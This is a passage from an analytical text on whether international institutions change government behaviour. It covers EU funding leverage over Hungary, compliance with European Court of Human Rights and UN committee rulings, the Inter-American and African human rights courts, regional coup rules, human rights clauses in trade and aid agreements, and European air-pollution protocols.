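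Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat in the European Parliament, argues that withholding EU money from Hungary helped to bring Orbán down. In the debate that tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* describes, she said that he could not have built his "mafia state" without EU funds and that it collapsed soon after they stopped. The money was an election issue, because Magyar campaigned on a promise to recover it. But Orbán stayed in power for more than three years after the first suspension, and voters had many other reasons to turn against such a long-serving government.

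The effect on the new government is easier to see, but it may be smaller than the 126 completed measures suggest. Magyar had promised to fight corruption, so he would probably have made some of these changes without any payment. The money probably affected how fast he acted and which laws he dealt with first. Hungary applied for the recovery money on 30 September, the last day any member could apply.

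The government moved more slowly where reform was less popular with its own supporters or less closely tied to the large payments. By early September it had not repealed Orbán's law restricting children's access to books and films about homosexuality and gender transition, or said it would. In October the EU was still withholding some funds over Hungary's child protection laws.

Orbán's party, Fidesz, says that the Union now applies a double standard. Kinga Gál, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, objects to the removal of Hungary's president, changes to the Constitutional Court and new limits on opposition politicians standing for election. Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026) reports that a constitutional amendment ended the terms of four of the court's judges, including its president, on 1 September. Fidesz has an obvious interest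 in making this complaint, and the new government can reply that it is undoing Orbán's capture of those institutions. But the Union criticised earlier governments in Hungary and Poland for interfering with judges, so it has to explain why this case is different.

Party loyalties make the question harder to settle. The European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, now wants to end the Article 7 case. Magyar's party is a member, and Fidesz was one until 2021. Dobrev accuses the group of ignoring Orbán's conduct for more than a decade. Monitoring by other governments and politicians can influence a state more than monitoring by experts, but the monitors may be lenient with their allies.

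The Article 7 case against Hungary was still open at the end of November 2026. The European Parliament could vote to end it in December, but this required a two-thirds majority, and the social democrats and Greens were reluctant. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reports that a leading liberal was willing to reconsider the case but did not want to give Hungary "a blank cheque". Tineke Strik, the Parliament's rapporteur on Hungary, did not expect her report until early 2027.

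Poland's case ended in May 2024, after a coalition under Donald Tusk replaced the Law and Justice government and began to restore the independence of the courts. In both countries, the decisive change came when voters removed the government. Neither earlier government had fully complied with the Union's conditions for funding, but those conditions gave their successors a reason to reform quickly and a detailed list of what to do.

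## Compliance with court judgments and with UN committee findings

Most international human rights bodies cannot withhold money or membership. They can find that a government broke a rule and tell it how to remedy the violation, but the government decides how much of that to do. Supervisors in the European and UN systems record what governments do in each case, so compliance with these findings is easier to measure than most other effects a treaty might have.

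### One group of states, a court and two committees

Von Staden's *Institutional Overlap and Comparative Effectiveness* counts rulings against 21 European states for torture and for inhuman or degrading treatment. By the end of 2019, the UN Committee against Torture and the UN Human Rights Committee had issued 167 adverse findings against these states. The European Court of Human Rights had issued 1,521 judgments in such cases against 19 of them. The other two, Denmark and Norway, had lost such cases only before the committees.

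He relied on each system's own supervisors to determine whether a government had complied. He counted a court judgment as a success if the Committee of Ministers had closed the case by the end of 2021, and a UN finding as a success if the UN committee's follow-up reports, the latest from 2020, described the outcome as satisfactory.

| Type of case | European Court | UN committees |
|---|---|---|
| Planned deportation | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 64 of 88 (72.7%) |
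| Abuse that had happened or was continuing | 544 of 1,493 (36.4%) | 12 of 79 (15.2%) |
| Friendly settlement | 14 of 14 (100%) | none |
| All cases | 568 of 1,521 (37.3%) | 76 of 167 (45.5%) |

The bottom row favours the UN committees, whose findings aren't even binding. But more than half of those findings concern planned deportations, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the court's judgments. Governments usually comply in deportation cases whoever decides them, and this lifts the committees' average. Statisticians know the pattern as Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison of totals points the other way from a comparison of like with like. If the court had heard the committees' mix of cases and kept its own success rate for each type, its overall rate would have been

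(88 × 0.714 + 79 × 0.364) ÷ 167 = 0.549,

or 54.9 per cent. The court would then be about 9 points ahead of the committees instead of 8 points behind.

For abuse that had already happened, the court's compliance rate is much higher than the committees', but 15 of the committees' 79 findings never appear in a follow-up report. Von Staden's rate treats all 15 as failures. Excluding them raises the committees' rate from 12 of 79 to 12 of 64, or 18.8 per cent. Even if governments had complied in all 15 cases, the rate would be 27 of 79, or 34.2 per cent, still slightly below the court's. Compliance in all 15 is very unlikely, because a government that has complied has every reason to report it. The count of 12 is also generous, since the Committee against Torture called five of those outcomes only partly satisfactory.

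Russia lowers both compliance rates. It accounts for 856 of the court's 1,521 judgments and a good share of the committees' findings on past abuse. Without Russia, the rates for past abuse rise to 56.8 per cent for the court and 26.5 per cent for the committees, so the court's rate is still about twice the committees'. Russia did enough for the Committee of Ministers to close 181 of its cases, but it appears not to have complied with any UN finding in the sample.

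The tie on deportations is harder to interpret. The court's rate comes from only 14 judgments, and three of the four still open were against Russia. Without Russia, the court's rate is 10 out of 11, or 91 per cent. Excluding the 15 deportation findings with no follow-up information also raises the committees' rate, to 88 per cent. The two systems therefore stay roughly level after both exclusions.

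It is less clear that both numbers come from the same governments. Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland account for 80 of the committees' 88 deportation findings, and all three give such findings special weight in asylum cases. The Danish Refugee Appeals Board regularly reopens a case after a committee finding, and in Switzerland a finding by the Committee against Torture can count as new evidence. Compliance with the committees' findings might be lower among governments that have no such practice.

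The court deals with most threatened deportations through interim orders rather than judgments. These orders require a government to wait while the court considers the case. The court issued well over 5,000 of them between 2005 and 2021, mostly to stop people being sent somewhere dangerous, so the 14 judgments are a small and possibly unusual part of its work on deportation. Nobody systematically reports whether governments obeyed the interim orders.

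### What binding status adds

Von Staden explains the pattern by how much each remedy demands of the government. A government that loses a deportation case has to issue a residence permit and perhaps pay some benefits, and it can take credit for preventing torture. A government that loses a case about past abuse may have to reopen an investigation, pay the victim, change how its police work and accept that they tortured someone. Governments carry out the easier remedies under either system, but he argues that the court's higher status and the pressure from other governments start to matter for the harder ones.

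National law can also give regional judgments more force than UN committee findings. German courts "must" consider Strasbourg's judgments but only "should" address the views of UN committees. A German who wins in Strasbourg can use the judgment as grounds to reopen a civil or criminal case at home, while a UN committee finding does not give the same right. National judges can, however, give a universal treaty some of the force of a regional one without any change to the treaty. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court held that the views of the UN committee on discrimination against women were binding on Spain, although the country's Constitutional Court had reached the opposite conclusion about UN views in 2002.

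Von Staden's chapter compares simple percentages without holding other causes constant. *The In(significance) of Legal Status*, by Ullmann and von Staden, goes further by matching similar decisions from a set of more than 2,300 issued between 1979 and 2021 by nine UN committees, the Strasbourg court and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. It also uses survival analysis, which estimates how soon open cases are resolved, so an unresolved judgment from last year doesn't count as a failure in the same way as one from 1995. It finds that binding status doubles the chances of compliance.

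To see what doubling could mean over time, suppose governments comply each year with 10 per cent of the outstanding committee findings and 20 per cent of the outstanding judgments. After five years they would have complied with 41 per cent of the findings and 67 per cent of the judgments.

Ullmann and von Staden found that binding status mattered more in countries with a weak rule of law. They had expected the reverse, because officials in countries with a strong rule of law should care whether a ruling is legally binding. One possible reason is that governments with strong legal traditions tend to comply either way. The result is hard to reconcile with von Staden's chapter, which concludes that weakly democratic states comply equally badly with both systems. Russia has 181 closed cases but no satisfactory UN outcomes, which fits the newer result better.

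However, the binding decisions all came from regional courts and the non-binding ones from UN committees, so the comparison still does not separate the effect of legal status from that of other differences between courts and committees.

At least one difference between the Strasbourg court and the UN committees has little to do with power. The court names a sum of money and a deadline, while most committees seldom say how much a victim should get. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, compensation is the remedy that governments carry out least often for the committees and most readily for regional courts. This fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that many breaches result from unclear wording. The committees could start naming amounts without any new powers, although a government that objects to paying at all would still refuse.

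OpenGlobalRights also reports wider UN figures, covering over 1,400 findings by eight committees between 1979 and 2019. *A Room Full of ‘Views’* (Ullmann and von Staden, 2024) introduced the data set. Governments complied with between 19 and 39 per cent of the findings, depending partly on whether partial compliance is given partial credit. For example, a government that pays a victim but prosecutes nobody scores zero on an all-or-nothing count and perhaps a half on a graded one. Compliance dropped in the early 2000s as the committees issued more findings, recovered in the early 2010s and then levelled off at around 40 per cent.

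Other researchers have put compliance at 50 to 60 per cent for the European human rights system but only 14 per cent for the Inter-American Court, which is also regional and binding. The governments that complied most with the UN committees include Switzerland and Finland, but also Uruguay, Panama, Sierra Leone and Namibia. Governments with a capable and independent civil service carried out remedies for victims more often and faster, and were even more likely to do so where campaigners were free to press them. This pattern is close to what Simmons's theory predicts and has little to do with region.

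### What it means to close a case

The court's success rate depends on when the Committee of Ministers closes a case, and the committee changed its practice in 2017. It divides judgments into leading cases, which reveal a new problem in a country's law or practice, and repetitive cases, which arise from a problem it already knows about. Suppose a prison is so overcrowded that the court finds its conditions degrading. The first judgment is the leading case, and judgments for the next 50 prisoners who win are repetitive cases. Before 2017, all 51 cases would generally have stayed open until the government dealt with the overcrowding. Since then, the committee has been able to close a prisoner's case once that prisoner has received what is due, even if the prison is as crowded as before.

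The committee closed 3,437 cases in 2017, up from 1,805 the year before. The number still open against current members fell from 8,368 at the end of 2016 to 3,568 three years later. The applicants in the closed cases had received their individual remedies. But much of the fall came from clearing a backlog under the new practice, so it is a poor measure of whether governments had fixed the problems behind the cases.

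Von Staden took his count at the end of 2021, so some of the court's lead on past abuse may come from cases in which the government paid the victim but did not reform the police. His data don't show how many. The two systems also differ in who judges compliance. UN experts judge compliance with their own findings, while in Strasbourg the governments judge one another. IPS Journal's *The most deceptive form of stability* warns that this leaves governments room to interpret compliance generously, and those that expect to lose cases themselves have an obvious reason to do so.

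Leading cases are a better guide to whether a country's law or practice has changed. The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026) shows that only 194 of the 949 cases closed in 2025 were leading cases, although this was a fifth more than in 2024. At the end of the year, 1,162 leading cases against member states remained open, slightly more than a year earlier, and 526 of them had been open for more than five years. Including repetitive cases, the total was 3,889.

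A case can stay open even when a government is acting on the judgment, because changing a country's prisons or courts takes years. Of the 194 leading cases that closed in 2025, 85 had been open for more than five years. One closed case concerned an Armenian judge who lost his post and could not challenge the decision in court. Armenia changed its constitution and gave disciplinary cases against judges to a new independent body, which the Strasbourg court has since accepted as a proper tribunal. The judgment was probably not the only reason for the constitutional change, but the remedy went well beyond a payment to the applicant.

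Ukraine, Türkiye, Azerbaijan, Italy, Romania and Moldova account for about 65 per cent of the open cases against members. Ukraine has 904 open cases, and its war makes it hard even to find the people it owes money. It still closed 97 cases in 2025. Romania closed 146, more than any other member, and cut its leading cases from 111 to 84.

Azerbaijan has stopped responding to the Committee of Ministers. It made two submissions in 2025, the last on 18 March, and ended the year with 397 open cases. In 112 of these, the committee was still waiting, more than six months after the deadline, to hear whether the victim had been paid. The committee has deplored the silence and encouraged Azerbaijan to resume talks. The UN committees respond in much the same way when a government ignores them.

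### Russia after expulsion

Russia's membership of the Council of Europe ended on 16 March 2022, three weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September. It remains bound by judgments about anything it did before the September date, and the court is still working through complaints about that period. The Committee of Ministers received another 158 judgments against Russia in 2025.

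Russia broke off contact about the judgments in March 2022 and passed laws that June to obstruct them. By the end of 2025, according to the Council of Europe, it had 3,025 open cases, almost 44 per cent of the committee's caseload. Of these judgments, 1,994 had become final before the expulsion, so Russia built up most of its backlog while it was still a member and taking part in the committee's meetings.

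Expelling a state with a poor record also raises the compliance rate of the remaining group, even if no government changes its conduct. In von Staden's country table, the Committee of Ministers had closed 21 per cent of the judgments against Russia and 58 per cent of those against the other states. Excluding Russia raises the overall rate from 37 to 58 per cent. People in Russia can no longer complain to Strasbourg about new abuses, but Russia remains a party to UN human rights treaties, whose committees can still examine its conduct. Compliance rates don't measure this advantage of universal treaties.

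European governments may yet find a way to make Russia pay what it owes under court judgments. EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026) puts the debt at more than €3.3 billion, including interest. Russia owes this under more than 1,700 judgments to over 50,000 people, including about 30,000 Georgians and 18,000 Russians. Awards over the war in Ukraine could be far larger. On 30 September 2026 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, proposed a fund that would recover Russian state assets and share them among people who have won cases. It also backed enforcement through national courts. About €260 billion of Russian central bank money has been frozen since 2022.

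These are proposals, and the Committee of Ministers has so far done little about the unpaid awards beyond counting them. Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone may lawfully spend the central bank's money. EJIL: Talk! argues that court awards offer the strongest legal ground, because Russia had accepted the court's jurisdiction. If that is right, a binding judgment for a definite sum is more useful than a UN committee's view, even after the state has left. But the awards could be collected only because European countries happen to hold the money. The same approach would not work against a government with no assets abroad, and paying past victims from frozen funds would not stop Russian police from torturing more people.

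### Why compliance rates are not treaty effects

A court can raise its compliance rate by ordering less, even if the government's conduct stays the same. Suppose that two courts each hear ten cases about beatings by the same police force. The first orders the government to pay each victim €5,000, and the second orders the same payment, a prosecution of the officers and a new law on detention. If the government pays every victim and does nothing else, the first court's rate of full compliance is 100 per cent and the second's is zero.

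Cases also reach courts and committees by different routes. In von Staden's sample, people won torture-related cases in Strasbourg about nine times as often as before the two UN committees. Many of the judgments against Russia concern the wars in Chechnya or routine police brutality, where abuse was government policy or was tolerated by the government. If victims of organised abuse tend to choose the stronger court, its compliance rate will be lower than if it heard the committees' cases. The 36.4 per cent rate for past abuse could therefore understate what the court achieves, although the rules on closing repetitive cases have the opposite effect.

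A compliance rate also covers only the governments that lost. A judgment against Britain may lead Germany to change its law before anyone complains, and the statistics omit cases that never arise. To test for this effect, Helfer and Voeten (2014), in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, matched the Strasbourg court's rulings on the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people with the laws of all 47 states then in the Council of Europe. They asked whether a ruling against one country made the others more likely to change the law or practice in question.

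Europe may have been growing more tolerant anyway, in which case laws would have changed even without the court. To allow for this, Helfer and Voeten also collected data on policies in the same field that the court's judgments had not affected. These policies show the general trend, much as non-joiners do in difference-in-differences.

Helfer and Voeten found that a judgment against one country substantially raised the probability of change across Europe. Their estimate could be too high if judges tend to rule on issues where governments are already conceding.

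The court's inconsistency helps with this problem. In every area Helfer and Voeten studied, the court ruled more than once that a practice did not violate the Convention before ruling that it did. Voeten explained on the political science blog The Monkey Cage that some of these contradictory rulings came only a year apart. Public opinion across a continent doesn't shift much in a year, so exactly when the court changed its position was partly a matter of chance. Voeten calls the method imperfect.

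The effect was very uneven. Where the public already accepted homosexuality and the government relied on urban, secular voters, the law changed without help from the Strasbourg court. Governments that drew their main support from rural, religious or nationalist voters tended to resist reform regardless of the court's rulings. The rulings mattered where public acceptance was low but the government had no ideological objection, and where national judges could use the court's precedents to strike down a law. Voeten estimates that a substantial number of countries, especially in eastern and southern Europe, have more liberal laws than they would have had without the court.

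This is stronger evidence of influence than any compliance rate, and it suggests that a regional court can have more effect than its record of closed cases implies.

However, changing a law is easier than changing behavior. Voeten found little evidence that the legal changes had noticeably shifted public attitudes or ended discrimination, and Moscow kept banning gay pride marches in violation of a court judgment.

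He also compares Europe with the rest of the world. Of the 25 countries with the lowest acceptance of homosexuality in the World Values Survey, nine are in Europe, and all nine have decriminalised it. Only four of the other 16 have no law against it. But most of the nine changed their laws in the 1990s, when many eastern European governments were trying to join the Council of Europe and the European Union. The prospect of membership may therefore explain part of the difference that seems due to the court.

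## Regional bodies and conditional agreements outside Europe

Many governments subject to the Strasbourg court also belong to the European Union or want to join it, so it is hard to tell what the court achieves alone. The regional courts in the Americas and Africa have no partner that can offer governments money and market access as the EU does, so their records are a better guide to what a regional court can do by itself.

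### The Inter-American Court

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, based in Costa Rica, hears cases against members of the Organization of American States (OAS) that have ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and accepted the court's jurisdiction. Its judgments are binding and usually require more than payment. The court may order a government to prosecute soldiers, treat survivors, search for bodies or change a law.

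*Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues, 2019) followed all 1,782 orders the court had issued by the end of 2018. Governments had fully carried out about a third of them. The table combines the paper's estimates of how long each remedy takes with compliance rates from a 2023 study cited in *The Price of Justice* (Haglund and Parente, 2025).

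| Remedy | Compliance rate | Expected years to full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 64.2% | 7 |
| Changes to prevent a repeat | 29.8% | 24 |
| Rehabilitation, such as medical care | 17% | 38 |
| Prosecution of those responsible | 10.7% | 80 |

The expected time to compliance is 1 divided by the chance of compliance in a given year, so an order with a 10 per cent chance each year takes ten years on average. The 80 years for prosecutions reflects an annual chance of little more than 1 per cent and is not a forecast.

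Measuring time matters because a simple compliance rate makes a court look less effective if it has issued many orders recently. At the end of 2010, governments had fully complied with 30 per cent of the court's orders. Leaving out orders from the preceding three years raises the figure to 41 per cent.

The court's record also looks worse because it now issues more orders per case. Its average judgment contained three orders until 2000 and about eight afterwards, and a case stays open until the government has carried out every one. If a government had an 80 per cent chance of carrying out each of eight unrelated orders, it would complete all of them in only 17 per cent of cases. At the end of 2024 the court was supervising 1,755 orders in 322 cases, according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2024*. In 84 of those cases only one or two orders remained, mostly difficult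 ones such as finding and punishing the culprits.

Even payment can take from two months to 21 years. Haglund and Parente found that governments pay more slowly when the sum is large, when there are many victims, and when the victims are people the public dislikes, such as convicted criminals. The first two factors fit Chayes and Chayes's view that governments often lack the means to comply, while the third reflects unwillingness to pay.

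No committee of ministers follows up the Inter-American Court's judgments. The court can report a defiant government to the OAS General Assembly, but it has done so in only fifteen cases, and *Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance in the Inter-American Court* (Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa, 2024) describes this option as ineffective. Since 2007 the judges have instead summoned officials to hearings, usually private and about two hours long, where the officials and the victims' lawyers try to agree on a timetable for compliance.

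When Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa matched similar orders, governments fulfilled about 5 per cent a year with a hearing and 2 per cent without. At those rates, an order would take an average of 20 years with hearings and 50 without. Difference-in-differences gave a consistent result. The effect does not show in the raw rates, which are about 6 per cent a year with or without a hearing, because the judges tend to call hearings about the hardest orders. The benefit faded soon after each hearing, so a government would need one every year to keep up the faster pace. Hearings also worked only where campaigners could organise freely.

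Compliance varies widely between countries in the same system, which averages do not show. Ecuador typically showed some compliance within six years. Haiti and Trinidad and Tobago had carried out no orders, and Venezuela had done almost nothing. Trinidad and Tobago renounced the American Convention in 1998 and Venezuela in 2012. Neither lost access to a common market or a development fund by leaving.

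### Governments that closed the door to the African Court

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, based in Tanzania, has even less power over its members. Individuals and non-governmental organisations can bring a case against a government directly to the court only if that government has made a separate declaration allowing it, and the government can later withdraw the declaration.

Twenty-one of the African Union's 55 members have not ratified the treaty that created the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, according to Amnesty International's *Africa* (2026). Only twelve members have ever allowed direct complaints to the court, and five of those have since withdrawn that permission.

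| State | Year of withdrawal | Dispute with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 2016 | A jailed opposition leader's case was about to be heard |
| Tanzania | 2019 | It had lost more cases than any other state |
| Benin | 2020 | The court ordered it not to exclude opposition candidates from elections |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2020 | The court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant for an opposition politician |
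| Tunisia | 2025 | A 2022 judgment told it to return to constitutional democracy |

Losing in court does not fully explain why all five states left. Rwanda withdrew before the judgment in its case. Legalbrief's *Benin and Ivory Coast withdraw AfCHPR declarations* reports that Benin's government maintains it gave notice in March 2020, before the order about its elections. Benin had, however, already lost an important case in 2019. Côte d'Ivoire was more direct, with its spokesman complaining of the court's "serious and intolerable actions", according to Africa Briefing's *Côte d’Ivoire withdraws from African Human Rights and Peoples Court*.

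These withdrawals suggest that the court's rulings mattered to governments, which have little reason to leave a court whose orders don't affect them. But the withdrawals also shield governments from new complaints when their citizens most need to bring them. African Court Coalition, a group that supports the court, lists seven states that still allow direct access: Burkina Faso, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, The Gambia, Malawi, Mali and Niger. Soldiers have seized power in four of the seven since 2020, so a state's place on the list is weak evidence of how it treats its people.

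Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, sees the optional declaration as a basic mistake. But until 1998, European states could also choose whether to accept complaints to Strasbourg. Eastern European governments accepted them in the 1990s partly because they wanted to join the Council of Europe and then the European Union. African governments had no comparable benefit to gain by accepting complaints or to lose by refusing them.

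### Rules against coups

Regional bodies outside Europe have one severe penalty, which they reserve mostly for coups. A democracy clause in a treaty lets an organisation suspend or punish a member whose elected government is overthrown. The Organization of American States (OAS) adopted its first rules of this kind in 1991. The African Union's 2007 charter on democracy also covers leaders who refuse to accept an election defeat or who change the constitution to stay in power. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) goes furthest, because it can send troops.

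Jacob Wobig (2015) found fewer coup attempts against democratic governments covered by such clauses. The threat could plausibly deter an officer who needs foreign recognition and aid. But governments with loyal armies may also find it easiest to sign, so a comparison of coup rates cannot fully separate the effect of the clauses from that of army loyalty. Palestini, in *Regional democracy protection*, reviews three decades of research and concludes that the overall effect on democracy remains unclear.

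Suspension also deters coup plotters less if they expect it to end. The OAS suspended Honduras after a coup in 2009. The new government held out and organised an election that November, and the deposed president never returned to office. Within two years, most other governments had recognised the election's winner.

Whether an organisation acts depends on politics. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, examined how regional organisations responded to rigged elections in Latin America and the formerly communist countries. The organisations were less likely to punish a country of high geopolitical importance, and more likely to punish one where election observers had been present. Monitoring therefore matters even when enforcers are reluctant, because a published report of fraud is awkward to ignore.

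Palestini also finds that presidents and prime ministers, who decide when to enforce these rules, are quicker to defend a fellow leader than to punish one. In 2012 two South American organisations suspended Paraguay after its parliament hastily impeached the president, although the country's constitution allowed impeachment. A president who gradually takes control of the courts can expect more lenient treatment than a general who seizes power by force.

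### Africa since 2020

ECOWAS has shown that military force can enforce an election result. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia for 22 years, refused to leave office after losing an election in December 2016. West African troops crossed the border the following month, and he went into exile. The Gambia is small and almost surrounded by Senegal, and it had an elected successor ready to take over.

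After soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, ECOWAS closed borders, froze assets and threatened to invade. Niger's army stayed in power, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso promised to fight alongside it. ECOWAS never sent troops and lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024. By then all three countries had announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they formally left in January 2025. They stayed in the West African currency union, which would have been much more expensive to quit.

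The record elsewhere is little better. Amani Africa's *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* counts eleven coups in nine African countries since 2020. The African Union suspended eight of the nine countries, and seven were still suspended at the time of the count. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* notes that penalties did not prevent second coups in Sudan, Mali or Burkina Faso. It also reports that Africa averaged 1.8 coups a year by 2023, up from a low of 0.8.

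These numbers don't prove that the rules had no effect. Jihadist insurgencies were spreading across the Sahel, and without the rules there might have been even more coups. But the African Union does not apply its rules evenly. It never suspended Chad, where the army installed the late president's son in 2021. The union's charter forbids coup leaders to stand in the elections that restore civilian rule, but Gabon's coup leader stood in April 2025 and won, and the union lifted the country's suspension within weeks. Amani Africa argues that such decisions have made coups rewarding again by letting coup leaders become recognised heads of state.

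### Clubs that protect their rulers

Regional cooperation can also make governments harder to remove. Cottiero (2020), in *Cooperation in the Shadow of Future Crisis*, models some regional organisations as mutual insurance for leaders who fear a coup. Each leader helps a neighbour in trouble because he may need the same help later. Such organisations may be very good at enforcing their members' promises to keep one another in power.

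During mass protests in Bahrain in 2011, Saudi and Emirati forces entered the country in the name of the Gulf Cooperation Council, an organisation of six Arab monarchies, and the monarchy survived. Isabel Linzer and Nate Schenkkan (2021) documented 608 cases in which 31 authoritarian governments pursued their exiles in 79 other countries. They also reported that the Gulf council and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and several central Asian states, had expanded joint efforts against exiles. Most governments can pursue exiles without a regional organisation, so the total does not measure what the two organisations added.

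Authoritarian governments also use favourable reports from friendly monitors to counter criticism from others. After Belarus's 2020 presidential election, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, found only minor violations, while the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Council of Europe accused the government of fraud. Palestini notes that a government belonging to several organisations can choose the verdict it prefers.

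Maria Debre argued in 2021 that regional organisations help authoritarian regimes last longer. The examples make this plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Secure monarchies may find it easier to build such organisations, which would make membership look more protective than it is. But if frightened rulers are the keenest to join, membership would look less protective than it is. Either way, the conduct that regional pressure encourages depends on what the members want from one another.

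### Trade and aid with human rights terms

Some agreements attach conditions to trade or aid without offering membership in an organization. For example, a treaty signed in 2000 between the European Union and African, Caribbean and Pacific countries allowed the EU to suspend benefits if a partner violated human rights and talks failed to resolve the matter.

In a 2005 study of 177 countries from 1972 to 2002, Hafner-Burton compared trade agreements with "hard" and "soft" human rights standards. Hard standards tie benefits to respect for human rights, while soft standards mention rights without setting any such condition. Hard standards were often followed by less repression, but soft standards and ordinary human rights treaties were not.

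Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt re-examined the question in 2013 and found that the benefit of hard standards disappeared once they accounted for selection effects. It is therefore doubtful that these agreements have an effect on average.

Since 1995 the EU has included a human rights clause in its agreements as standard, not just in those with partners that seem likely to reform. Governments still choose whether to sign, which leaves some room for selection. Daniela Donno and Michael Neureiter (2018) found that the clauses were associated with better conduct only in countries that depended more heavily on EU aid. This fits the evidence from the rotating EU presidency, where extra aid with conditions brought improvements that soon faded.

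In Togo, the Union's leverage over aid led to specific reforms but did not change who ruled. The Union had cut most aid in 1993 because of the government's repression. In 2004 President Gnassingbé Eyadéma's government made 22 commitments in the hope of getting the aid back. It freed prisoners and ended jail terms for most press offences. Eyadéma died the next year, and the army put his son in power.

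The agreements with hard standards help separate *L*, the effect of limited membership, from *S*, the effect of monitoring and enforcement. Togo was never going to join the European Union, so membership of a European club cannot explain anything it did in 2004. The African Union and ECOWAS offer the reverse case, because their members share a region and a set of ambitious rules but have much less to withhold from one another. The comparison is rough, since aid-dependent countries differ from others in many ways. Still, it favours *S* over *L*, provided that *S* means penalties a government expects to suffer rather than powers written in a treaty. ECOWAS had the strongest powers on paper of any of these organisations, yet three of its members chose to leave.

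## Pollution, bribery, money laundering and nuclear safeguards

In human rights, the regimes with the strongest courts and penalties are also small and mostly European, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of enforcement. Regimes in other fields combine size and enforcement differently. The Montreal Protocol, which every country has joined, bans trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members. The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members and no binding rules, yet it has changed banking laws in countries that never joined. The table sorts the main regimes from four fields into the categories used earlier for the torture conventions.

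| | Weak monitoring or enforcement | Strong monitoring or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited membership** | Helsinki Protocol on sulphur (1985): no penalties | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention (1997): demanding peer review. Financial Action Task Force (1989): public lists that banks act on. European and Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspectors |
| **Open to all states** | Kyoto Protocol on climate (1997): penalties on paper. UN Convention against Corruption (2003): mild peer review | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987): trade bans. Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968): nuclear inspections |

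The Helsinki and Kyoto protocols both had good monitoring, but they are on the left because a government that missed its target lost little or nothing in practice.

### Sulphur and acid rain

In the 1960s scientists began to link acid lakes in Scandinavia to sulphur dioxide from the rest of Europe. European and North American governments agreed on a general convention on air pollution in 1979 and added the Helsinki Protocol in 1985. Its members had to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, to at least 30 per cent below the 1980 level by 1993. A shared network collected emissions data, measured the quality of air and rain, and modelled where the wind carried the pollution.

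Every member of the Helsinki Protocol complied, and sulphur pollution has continued to fall. Syke, Finland's environment institute, reports that European emissions have dropped by 80 per cent since the 1990s. But Britain, Poland, Greece and Ireland stayed out of the protocol, so its members may have been the countries that expected to meet the target anyway.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) tried to correct for this in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, using data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. Countries that ratified cut their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

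In a 2007 draft of *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta used a longer record of 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They estimated that the protocol cut members' emissions by about 3 per cent a year, which would add up to 22 per cent over eight years. Their model gave each country its own steady rate of growth or decline in emissions. In the published version (2011), they also allowed each country's trend to curve, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

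Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that these trend lines absorbed most of the effect. She built a synthetic control for each member from countries that had not ratified, including some outside Europe and North America. Her data went back to 1970 and excluded countries disrupted by the collapse of the Soviet Union. Measured from 1980, members' sulphur emissions were 23 per cent below those of the synthetic controls after five years and 22 per cent below after ten.

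The whole gap had therefore opened by about 1985, when governments first signed the protocol. If Isaksen counts from 1987, when it took effect, the estimate is small and insignificant. She prefers 1980 because the 1979 convention was mainly about sulphur and because governments that expected a target may have started cutting emissions early. She also mentions the alternative explanation that countries whose emissions were already falling were keener to ratify. The same problem arises with candidates that reform before they join the European Union.

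Energy policy gives some reason to take the alternative seriously. France and Sweden, which both joined the protocol, opened a series of nuclear power stations in the early 1980s that they had planned largely to save oil. A synthetic control matched on emissions up to 1980 would not account for a change of fuel that a government had planned but not yet made by then.

Isaksen's result for nitrogen oxides is easier to credit to a treaty. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required members to bring these emissions back to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. The gap between members' emissions and the comparison kept growing after they signed, from 11 per cent after five years to 18 per cent after ten. An earlier study by Espen Bratberg and others, which she cites, used a different method, difference-in-differences, and found a similar reduction of about 2.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over five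 years.

So a limited group without penalties may have cut one pollutant by a tenth or more, though the obligations were not very demanding. Isaksen also cites Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta, who simulated the next sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. They found that its targets were close to what each government would have chosen by itself, given what its neighbours were doing.

### Kyoto's delayed penalties

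The Kyoto Protocol has universal membership, with 192 parties, but sets binding targets for only 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries and the European Union, according to *The Kyoto Protocol*, a web page by the UN's climate body, the UNFCCC. Together they had to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5 per cent from the 1990 level during 2008–2012. They had to report their emissions every year, and the treaty set up a system for reviewing the figures.

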